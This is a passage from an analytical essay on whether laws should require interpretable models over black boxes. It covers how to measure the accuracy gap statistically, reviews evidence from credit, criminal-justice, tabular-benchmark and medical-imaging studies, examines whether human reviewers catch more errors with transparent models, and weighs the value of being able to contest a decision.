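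Their fuller measure of L(m) treats a model as a series of steps and adds up the errors of the partial models along the way, with weights that the analyst chooses. Under this measure, the iris tree with the useful first question can rank higher. A simple count is more suitable for a statute, because the parties would argue over the weights.

A restriction on form can also reduce error. Dziugaite and colleagues split the error of a trained model into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted class, and estimation error is whatever the trained model adds because it learned from limited data. Writing A and E for the two parts, the accuracy gap is

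gap = (A for interpretable models − A for all models) + (E for interpretable models − E for all models)

The first bracket can never be negative, because the interpretable models are a subset of all the models, so the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. The second bracket can be negative, because there are fewer ways to overfit with a smaller class of models.

For example, suppose the best possible black box is wrong 24% of the time and the best possible interpretable model 26%. With few training cases, overfitting might add five percentage points to the black box's error and one to the interpretable model's. Their errors would then be 29% and 27%, a gap of minus two points, and the interpretable model would be more accurate. With many more cases, overfitting might add only 0.5 and 0.2 points, making the gap plus 1.7. In the standard theory that Dziugaite and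 colleagues use, the upper limit on estimation error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, so four times the data halves the limit. A hospital with 2,000 patients and a national health service with two million could therefore both measure the gap correctly on the same task and get opposite signs.

This argument assumes that the analyst finds the model with the lowest training error in each class, which can be harder when the class is small. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case where no known method can efficiently learn a short formula, although a much longer equivalent is easy to learn. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to find sparse models take significantly longer to train. Part of a measured gap may therefore exist because the analyst stopped searching too soon.

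### Fitting both models and calculating the interval

A company that tries only one interpretable method may not find the best interpretable model. Billa and colleagues ran seven such methods on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. Measurable features of a dataset, such as its size or class balance, did not reliably predict which method would perform best. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default or rearrest, the analyst therefore has to try several methods.

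The analyst then has to keep some cases out of training and tuning. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used 60% of their records to train the models, 20% to choose their settings, and the remaining 20% to test them. They looked at each model's test result only once for each split of the data and set of inputs. Picking the best of twenty versions by test score would overstate its accuracy, since part of its lead would be luck. They also chose their margin in advance, at half a percentage point of correctly ranked pairs, so the results could not influence it.

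Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases where one model is right and the other wrong affect the gap. Suppose the black box is right in 73.0% of cases and the interpretable model in 71.5%, and exactly one of them is right in 12% of cases. Call the share where only the black box is right b, and the share where only the interpretable model is right c. Then b + c = 0.12 and b − c = 0.015, which gives b = 0.0675 and c = 0.0525. In 10,000 test cases the results look like this:

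| | Interpretable model right | Interpretable model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 6,625 | 675 |
| Black box wrong | 525 | 2,175 |

The black box gains 675 cases and loses 525, a net gain of 150 in 10,000, or 1.5 points. The standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically vary from one sample of test cases to another, is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n] = √[(0.12 − 0.000225) ÷ 10,000] = 0.0035

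A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 0.7 points, on either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.8 to 2.2 points. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error is 1.09 points and the interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6 points. The smaller test is consistent both with the interpretable model being slightly more accurate and with the black box being more than three points ahead. How a regulator should respond to such a result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

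If the analyst had tested the two models on separate groups of 10,000 people, the interval would have been about 0.3 to 2.7 points, nearly twice as wide. If the models disagree at the same rate, measuring the gap to within half a point either way takes about 18,400 test cases, more than twice the number of people in the Broward County dataset. So a rule with a margin of half a point would be hard to apply in a single county or hospital.

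The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were selected for testing. Training the models again on different records would also change the result, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues repeated the whole exercise with five random splits. No formula of this kind accounts for a badly designed comparison.

### How a comparison can mislead

The most obvious fault in these comparisons is a weak baseline. Rudin gives the example of comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018, and partly blames academic publishing. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no gain, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly. Hand adds that researchers may get the best results from a favourite method simply because they know how to use it.

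Evidence from medicine fits this account. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019) gathered 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning. There was no average difference in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, but in the 137 at high risk, machine learning led by a margin equivalent to raising the share of correctly ranked pairs from 75% to about 81%. The review counted classification trees as machine learning, and some of those are interpretable, so its two groups do not match black boxes and interpretable models exactly. Still, the results suggest that careless comparisons tend to favour the newer method. A campaigner for interpretable models could rig the comparison the other way by using a poorly tuned black box, so each side should be allowed to submit its best model for the same test.

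A comparison on a fixed dataset can miss a benefit of interpretability, because analysts who understand a model may spot faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back as far as the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results let the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models they found were sparse. This is her own account of one project, and a black box trained on the corrected data might have improved as well. A fair comparison would therefore let the analysts use the interpretable model to help clean the data, then fit both kinds of model again.

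Accuracy also treats all errors alike, although jailing someone who would not have reoffended is a very different mistake from releasing someone who will. Hand notes that most comparative studies assume the errors are equally serious, and suspects that this is rarely appropriate. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether stated risks match what happens. Among patients with a stated risk of 20%, for example, about one in five should have the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting calibration and usefulness for the decision as well as how well a model ranks patients, and warns that comparing calibration often takes more data. In the 2019 review, 79% of studies did not address calibration.

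In the heart attack survey, models that ranked people almost equally well differed greatly in calibration. Most of them, including the interpretable one, misstated risk by 23 to 29 percentage points on average, while two black boxes were off by about one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues traced the larger errors to a training setting that gave extra weight to the rarer outcome. A simple correction brought every model to within half a point. A regulator who saw only the uncorrected figures could have blamed interpretability for errors caused by the training setting.

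Averages can also hide differences between groups. With one cut-off for everybody, the interpretable model in that survey detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but 75.4% of women's, and a boosted-tree model had almost the same difference. The gap between the two models was close to zero, yet both performed poorly for women. In another task, two models with equal overall accuracy could perform differently on each group, so the report should give the gap for each group with its own interval, which will be wider.

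Finally, the test cases may differ from the people the model is used on. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which identified the type of machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. That shortcut would raise the network's score in a test at the same hospital but cause errors at a hospital with different equipment.

Time can have a similar effect. Hand trained a decision tree and a simpler linear rule on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers in a large British bank's personal loan data. The tree did better on other customers from the same period, but its advantage began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would not have known the outcomes of the first 5,000 until about then. By the time it could have used the tree, much of the advantage would have gone. Complex models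 gain their advantage from fine detail, which tends to change sooner than the main pattern.

This does not always happen. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 respondents from 2023, the scores changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. A regulator can check whether it happens by requiring the final test to use the most recent cases from the place where the model will operate. Lending has another problem that newer data will not fix. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Both models' scores therefore cover only accepted applicants, and the gap among refused applicants remains unknown unless the bank lends to some of them.

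## Where the gap is absent and where it is real

Few published comparisons follow all five steps, but enough come close to show a pattern. On tabular data, a carefully built interpretable model usually scores within one or two percentage points of the best black box and sometimes matches it. On images, the few gaps that have been measured are larger. Some of the widest published gaps have little bearing on a mandate because the only interpretable model tested was linear.

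### Loans, power cables and seizures

In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers' credit histories for a competition to explain black boxes that predicted default. The organisers thought no interpretable model could be accurate on these data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared seven kinds of model on them, using 23 facts about each borrower. The most accurate was an interpretable additive model, which adds up points within groups of related facts and then combines the groups. It was right about 73.8% of borrowers and had an AUC of 0.806, meaning it ranked 806 of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly.

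The best black box, a support vector machine that draws a curved boundary between the two groups, was right 72.7% of the time and ranked 799 pairs correctly. Boosted trees scored 72.3% and 789. Even logistic regression, at 73.1% and 801, was slightly ahead of every black box. These leads are too small to prove that the interpretable models are better, since most of the figures varied by two or three percentage points across the ten test sets. But there is no sign that choosing an interpretable model reduced accuracy.

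Much smaller models lost little accuracy. A decision tree with seven final branches was right about 72% of the time. An additive model with eleven inputs and no terms combining them was right 72.4% of the time and ranked 791 pairs correctly.

The borrowers in these data seem to be an unusually difficult group to predict, all at high risk of default. Rudin and colleagues treat success on such hard data as a promising sign for other problems, but the opposite inference is at least as plausible. When borrowers are this much alike, chance probably decides much of who defaults, so a complicated model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple one. Its advantage might be larger in a more varied population.

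In a second early example, Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The gap between black boxes and interpretable models was therefore also at most 1%, provided that the comparison included both kinds.

There is less evidence about the accuracy gap for the seizure score 2HELPS2B. According to appliedAI's *interpretability tradeoff*, a set of teaching slides, the score ranks 819 of every 1,000 pairs of patients correctly, and its stated risks are off by 2.7 percentage points on average. Those figures cover only the score, so measuring the gap would also require the results of a well-tuned black box on the same patients.

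Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She has probably looked harder than most people, but mostly at noisy tabular problems, where her own theory predicts no accuracy gap.

### Why one of the best models is often simple

The FICO models were similarly accurate but relied on the inputs to different degrees. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, the error measure rose by 18% for the boosted trees but only 1% for the additive model. Scrambling the share of available credit the borrower was using raised the error measure by 23% for logistic regression and left it unchanged for the additive model. Two lenders could therefore use similarly accurate models and refuse people for different reasons.

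The Rashomon set of a task is all the models in some broad class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time. The set can be very large. For the COMPAS data, one algorithm listed the 1,365 best small decision trees.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a set must contain a simple model. The argument treats models as points in space, with models that make similar predictions close together:

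1. Assume that every complicated model has a simple model within some distance δ (delta) of it.
2. Assume that the Rashomon set is roomy enough to contain a ball of radius δ.
3. The complicated model at the centre of that ball then has a simple neighbour inside the ball, and therefore inside the set.
4. If the set has room for many such balls, with centres at least 2δ apart, it contains at least that many simple models.

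The first assumption depends on how simple the model has to be. Decision trees can imitate almost any function if they can grow large enough, and any boosted-tree model is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But a statute that caps a tree at ten conditions leaves fewer models to choose from, and even the closest of them may approximate the complex model poorly. The second assumption is hard to check for a broad class of models because nobody can list them all.

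The theorem also allows a simple model to be less accurate than the best model, by up to the tolerance chosen to define the Rashomon set. In a legal rule, that tolerance would be the margin, so a legislature would still have to choose one.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why noisy outcomes should make the set larger. Suppose two released prisoners have identical records and only one reoffends. No model that uses those records can tell them apart. As such cases become more common, a model's error varies more from sample to sample, and its error on the training data becomes a worse guide to its error on new cases. Complicated models then overfit, and an analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models, as Rudin's argument requires.

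Only parts of this argument have been proved. One proof covers decision trees of various depths, under assumptions that the paper calls natural. Another covers ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, with noise in the inputs, whereas much of the noise in bail decisions is in the outcome. The analyst chooses whether to switch to a simpler class of models after seeing the results. With millions of records, overfitting may be so slight that cross-validation favours the complicated class, and then the argument no longer applies. The theory gives good reason to expect small accuracy gaps on noisy problems, but the gap still has to be measured in each case.

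### Additive models against boosted trees

The interpretable model that researchers most often test against black boxes is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds a table for each of a few selected pairs of inputs. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, using 68,500 runs. It concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, which does not rule out a gap on particular datasets.

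Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, gives more detailed figures from 24 real datasets on subjects including credit, health and marketing. Krishnamoorthy chose every model's settings without using the test cases, and counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect in each model, such as rules, table cells or the final branches of trees.

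| Model | Pairs ranked correctly, per 1,000 | Accuracy | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 909 | 87.9% | 3,051 |
| EBM (additive) | 908 | 87.4% | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 908 | 87.4% | 1,674 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules) | 900 | 86.6% | 133 |
| IAIML-R (weighted patterns, Krishnamoorthy's own method) | 900 | 86.8% | 140 |

The size of the gap depends on whether the EBM counts as interpretable. If it does, the gap is about one pair in 1,000, or 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. If only the compact models count, the gap is about nine pairs in 1,000, or one percentage point. A rule with a margin of half a percentage point would therefore keep LightGBM off the market only if the EBM counts as interpretable.

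The EBM has more parts than XGBoost, so a cap on the number of conditions would probably exclude it. Counting parts makes the EBM look a little harder to interpret than it is, because its table cells form curves that a person can look at, while the branches of 500 trees don't combine that way. But even the compact models have more than 130 parts, so the gap for a model that a judge could add up by hand may well be larger than nine pairs.

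On three small medical datasets of 155 to 768 patients each, the better of Krishnamoorthy's two methods ranked 5 to 10 more pairs per 1,000 correctly than any rival. This fits the theory that complicated models overfit when data are scarce. But picking the better of the two methods after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favor.

The EBM does less well on *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that uses the Elo system from chess to rate methods by how often each beats the others. With each method tuned and several versions of it combined, the EBM scored 1292, LightGBM 1532 and the neural network RealMLP 1569. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM's 240-point lead means it would beat the EBM on about four datasets in five.

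Elo scores don't measure how much a method wins by. LightGBM could win four times in five by only one pair in 1,000, a margin that would be consistent with Krishnamoorthy's averages but too small to matter to a regulator. The benchmark's other measure suggests that the differences are sometimes larger. Switching from the EBM to the best method for each dataset would have cut error by 14.4% on average, compared with 8.3% when switching from LightGBM.

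LightGBM's lead over the EBM came mostly from tuning and combining versions of each model, which raised LightGBM's score by 326 points and the EBM's by only 90. With default settings, LightGBM scored 1206 and the EBM 1202. A hospital that uses LightGBM's default settings may be giving up transparency without gaining accuracy, although CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 1432 without any tuning.

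The evidence above mainly concerns yes-or-no outcomes. For predicting quantities, such as the cost of a claim, Billa and colleagues did find a stable ranking of interpretable methods, with EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, at the top. Their comparison included no black boxes, but a regulator can use it to see which interpretable methods a company should have tried.

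### Newer black boxes

Black boxes have improved since those comparisons. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often mostly synthetic ones. It uses a table of past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new cases, without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters. On TabArena, the strongest version beat RealMLP, the best method that is not a foundation model, in 96% of comparisons.

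The lead is smaller in conditions closer to real use. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best overall when the test cases came from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

The *TabAbax* (2026) leaderboard does not measure the accuracy gap between black boxes and interpretable models, because it includes few interpretable methods. Published in November 2026, it ranks 41 methods on 142 datasets, with foundation models in the top places. The only interpretable methods are linear models, and the best of those won a quarter of its comparisons. The leaderboard includes no explainable boosting machines (EBMs), small decision trees or points scores.

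The same omission weakens the best recent study of lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of borrowers. TabPFN-3, an earlier foundation model, beat logistic regression on all 14. It ranked 764 of every 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 750 for CatBoost and 715 for logistic regression. The 49-pair gap between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression is far bigger than any in the FICO data, and a lender could cite it as proof that lenders need black boxes.

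It would be poor proof of a gap between interpretable models and black boxes, because the logistic regression had to give each numerical input a straight-line effect on its score. An extra thousand euros of income therefore counted the same for a poor applicant as for a rich one. An additive model, or a scorecard with separate points for each income band, doesn't have this limit and would probably recover some of the 50 pairs, but the study tested neither, so nobody knows how many. For datasets with more than 99 inputs, Baesens and colleagues also merged the inputs into blends before fitting any model, and an applicant could not follow a regression on those blends.

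The study also shows how much the gap depends on the portfolio and the measure. When the researchers removed defaulters from six of the datasets, cutting defaults from 15% of loans to 0.25%, TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression shrank from 67 pairs to 29, and CatBoost fell slightly behind logistic regression. TabPFN-3 also understated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender can correct this error afterwards, but one that relied on the raw figures would set aside too little money for losses.

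Foundation models may also help interpretable models catch up in accuracy. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which pairs of inputs an additive model should combine. The finished model is still additive, and the black box is used only during development.

### Images

Nobody expects a points score to read an X-ray. On raw data the realistic comparison is between an ordinary neural network and one whose designers have made part of its reasoning visible. The best-known design is the prototype network, or ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), a paper that Rudin co-wrote. It classifies a photograph of a bird as follows:

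1. A conventional neural network divides the picture into a grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with a set of stored prototypes. Each prototype is a patch from a training picture, such as the head of a particular cardinal.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest-matching patch.
4. It multiplies the similarities by fixed weights, adds them up for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

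When a prototype network identifies a bird, a person can check whether the patch it matched to a cardinal's head is a head, and how much the match added to the total score. But a deep network produces the numbers that describe each patch, so the person can see which patches the model treats as alike but not why. A statute that required the whole calculation to be interpretable would exclude prototype networks.

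In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues say that many such designs gain interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest image benchmarks. But in the original tests on photographs of 200 bird species, a ProtoPNet was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, though with some networks it was more accurate. Combining several ProtoPNets matched the accuracy of some of the best black boxes but left more prototypes to inspect.

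Medical images provide a more serious test. Mirai is a deep network that estimates from a mammogram how likely a woman is to develop breast cancer over the next five years. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) keeps Mirai's early layers and replaces the rest with a comparison of the left and right breasts. The risk score then depends on where the two differ most, and a radiologist can look at that place.

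Researchers tested the interpretable model AsymMirai and the black-box model Mirai on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai ranked 79 of every 100 pairs correctly and Mirai 84. For cancer within five years, AsymMirai ranked 66 correctly and Mirai 71. The team, which included Rudin, favours interpretable models and had no reason to exaggerate the loss, so the results are good evidence of a real gap for this design. Another interpretable design might do better, since AsymMirai uses only one kind of clue.

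In a Swedish trial of AI for detecting existing cancers on mammograms, Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. That means screening with AI found cancer in 67 more of every 1,000 women who had it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

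The trial did not test an interpretable alternative, so its figures indicate only what patients might lose if a law removed the AI without replacing it. Replacing it with an interpretable model could lose anywhere from none to all of the benefit. The AsymMirai result cannot narrow that range, because predicting a future cancer is a different task from finding a present one. Rudin's Senate proposal would not apply to this AI, since it covers only tabular data. A mandate that also covered images would risk losing the benefit before anyone had measured the accuracy gap.

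### Gaps by task

A positive gap in this table means the black box did better. Gaps are in correctly ranked pairs per 1,000 unless the table gives another unit.

| Task | Interpretable model tested | Gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious interpretable competitor** | | | |
| Loan default, FICO data | Two-layer additive model | −7, within the noise | Moderate: one unusual group of borrowers |
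| Reoffending, Broward County | Short rule lists | No significant difference | Moderate: one county |
| 24 mixed tabular datasets | EBM | 1 | Good, if an EBM counts as interpretable |
| 24 mixed tabular datasets | Compact rule models | 9 | Good, but the models have over 130 parts |
| Bird species in photographs | ProtoPNet | Up to 3.5 points of accuracy | Good, but nothing important depends on it |
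| Future breast cancer, from mammograms | AsymMirai | About 50 | Moderate: large test, one interpretable design |
| **Gap assumed or not properly measured** | | | |
| Power-grid failures, New York | Sparse models | At most 1% between algorithms | Weak: a brief account of one project |
| Loan default, 14 datasets | Logistic regression only | 50 | Weak: probably overstates the gap |
| Seizure risk in hospital | 2HELPS2B | Unknown | The figures cover the score alone |
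| Cancer detection at screening | None | Unknown | Strong that AI support helps, none on the gap |

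## How to decide whether transparency is worth the loss

An accuracy gap is easier to judge as a number of people than as a percentage. Suppose a black box is wrong in 27.0% of cases and the best interpretable model in 28.5%. Over 100,000 decisions, the interpretable model would make 1,500 more errors. A legislature that requires it accepts those extra errors, which may be worthwhile if being able to follow the model prevents as many errors elsewhere or has value that error counts leave out.

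### Turning the gap into harm

Supporters of interpretable models usually hope that a judge or doctor who can follow a model will notice when it is wrong. If all errors are equally harmful and nobody corrects the black box, the interpretable model matches the black box once reviewers correct 1,500 of the interpretable model's 28,500 errors, or about 5.3%.

The share of errors that reviewers must correct rises quickly under more realistic assumptions. The interpretable model is right 71,500 times, so if reviewers wrongly overrule 1% of those predictions, they add 715 errors and have to correct 2,215, or 7.8%, to compensate. Reviewers will also catch some of a black box's errors, sometimes because they know something about the case that the model doesn't. If they correct 10% of them, 24,300 remain, and reviewers of the interpretable model have to correct 14.7% of its errors to match that, even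 leaving aside wrongly overruled predictions. The decision depends on how much transparency improves the reviewers' corrections, which can't be measured by counting corrected errors without a comparison group.

Unequal costs can change the answer. Suppose the two models' errors in a bail court divide like this:

| | False alarms | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 15,000 | 12,000 | 27,000 |
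| Interpretable model | 18,000 | 10,500 | 28,500 |

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the two models do equal harm (39,000 units each) and the interpretable model needs no help from reviewers. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, the black box does 42,000 units of harm and the interpretable model does 46,500, so reviewers have to remove 9.7% of the interpretable model's harm to match the black box. Whether the interpretable model passes can therefore depend on a value judgement about how bad each error is.

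Developers can change a model's mix of errors by moving the cut-off above which it classes someone as high-risk, so a fair comparison sets each model's cut-off to suit the weight chosen for each kind of error. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) treat the choice of cut-off as normative, not empirical. They add that lenient and strict judges often differ because they prefer different kinds of error. If a legislature doesn't state the weights, whoever sets the cut-off chooses them.

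Assigning a cost to each error can also show where the loss occurs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examined decisions about kidneys from deceased donors. A system that settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than that of boosted trees. To match boosted trees, reviewers would have to reduce the system's decision cost by about 8.3%. Where two models had both certified a decision, the interpretable rules added essentially no decision cost. Most of the loss came from kidneys that only one model had certified, which were harder for every model. A mandate could require interpretable rules for the easy kidneys with almost no loss and treat the hard ones separately.

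### Whether people catch more errors with a model they can follow

The best-known experiments on this question had discouraging results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, which was a simple weighted sum. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction, but everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

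People who saw a two-input model and its weights were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was used to test whether people would catch the model's errors. The model greatly overpriced the apartment because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

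In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the researchers found no difference between the groups. In the fourth, transparency was harmful again, but the effect essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

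The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars to price apartments, and a judge reading three short rules may do better. Still, the results suggest that requiring a formula to be shown to reviewers is not enough and can backfire. A mandate could also require reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the model's output, and the software to flag unusual cases. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that judging first can reduce overreliance on AI advice, whereas richer explanations can increase it.

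Trials with clinicians mostly test explanations added to complicated models, so they bear on the question only indirectly. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an interpretable design. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, with and without help from a prototype network. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's predictions and 14.3 days when they could also see the matching images. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to accept its estimates. They had no training in estimating age by eye, which makes this a hard test of their ability to correct a model.

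*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when a heat map also showed which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The gain from adding the heat map was again not significant. If real, it would still be big enough to matter, because cutting the error rate from 12.3% to 11.5% removes 6.5% of the errors, more than the 5.3% in the break-even example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.3% reduction from a 12.3% error rate, a trial with two separate groups would need nearly 40,000 readings in each, and the surgeons made only 875 under each condition. Studies of this size can rule out a dramatic benefit from transparency, but they are too small to show whether reviewers reach the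 break-even point.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's errors.

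The study's own figures on wrong advice give that conclusion little support. When both the diagnosis and its accompanying text were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. The step-by-step advice was also correct more often (80% of cases against 75%), which could explain part of the gain. Radiologists shown a list of five possible diagnoses did much worse, following a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong. The format of an explanation matters, but a fluent explanation from a language model is very different from a points score that a doctor can add up.

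The Public Safety Assessment, an interpretable model, has been tested with judges in a randomised trial. It is a points score built from nine factors, including age and criminal history, and most mandates would produce a published formula of this kind. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw the score. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 25% when the judge had, but seeing it did not change how often the judge was wrong.

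The transparent score on its own did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. The judge did equally well with or without seeing the score. No hearing used a black box, so the trial cannot show whether the judge would have been worse at overruling an opaque score than a transparent one.

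Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. As NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* explains, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges, while the worse ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

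Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. The pattern fits judges who expect less blame for a mistaken decision if an algorithm recommended it, and such judges would have little reason to study the formula.

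These studies don't justify assuming a 5.3% correction rate in an impact assessment. The case for transparency is stronger for the people who build and inspect models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading apartments because they could see the weight the model gave to bathrooms. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong sign of imminent death. If a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could go wrong even though the patients were no sicker. An inspector who finds a fault like this can fix it for every later patient, rather than only for the one whose doctor spots it at the bedside.

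### Mistakes in the data

Some errors are made during data entry, before the model runs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, as in the COMPAS example, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 4.9% of forms with five entries.

A short form is less likely to contain a typing error, but each of its inputs carries more weight, so an error is more likely to change the decision. Suppose one in 50 long forms with typing errors leads to a wrong decision, compared with one in ten short forms with typing errors. Over 100,000 decisions, typing errors would then cause about 1,460 wrong decisions with the long form and 490 with the short one. The difference of 970 would offset nearly two-thirds of the 1,500-error gap. A regulator should count this difference only if the data used to measure the gap were cleaner than the data the model will receive in practice.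 Otherwise, the measured error rates already include the typing errors.

To notice a wrong entry, people need to see a model's inputs more than its formula. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a software fault fed the model wrong inputs, often because database queries returned zeros, which made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff saw only the score, so they can't have traced the calculation. They probably relied on what the caller had told them and on the county's records, which they could read themselves.

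A defendant can check the five entries in a short model in a minute and see how each one changed her score. An organisation with a black box could also show her the data it holds on her, but if there were 130 entries, she might find a wrong date and have no idea whether it affected the score.

### Reasons that error counts leave out

People can have good reason to want a transparent decision even if it is no more accurate. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to understand the rules an institution applies to them in order to speak up for themselves. A loan applicant who knows how the lender scores applicants can prepare a better application, and a prisoner who knows why the parole board refused her can challenge that reason. On this view, the 28,500 people the interpretable model gets wrong are better off than the 27,000 the black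 box gets wrong, because they can dispute the reasons for the decision.

The best reply is that the extra 1,500 people would rather not have had to contest a decision. Doing so takes time and often a lawyer, and many people never try. The owner of a black box can also tell people which changes in their data would have changed the result, as European law may already require. This reply is strong for loans, where applicants mainly want to know what to fix, but weaker for parole, where a prisoner may want to argue that the board should never have considered a certain fact and needs to know how the model used it.

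A related argument is that jailing someone because of a number nobody can explain seems disrespectful, even if the number is right, because it treats her as an object to sort. But respect also includes taking care not to harm people by mistake. A man who stays in jail because the law required the less accurate model could fairly complain that the state valued giving other people explanations above his freedom. His complaint is easy to overlook because nobody can tell which prisoners the black box would have correctly released, but a drafter who relies on respect should still take those prisoners into account.

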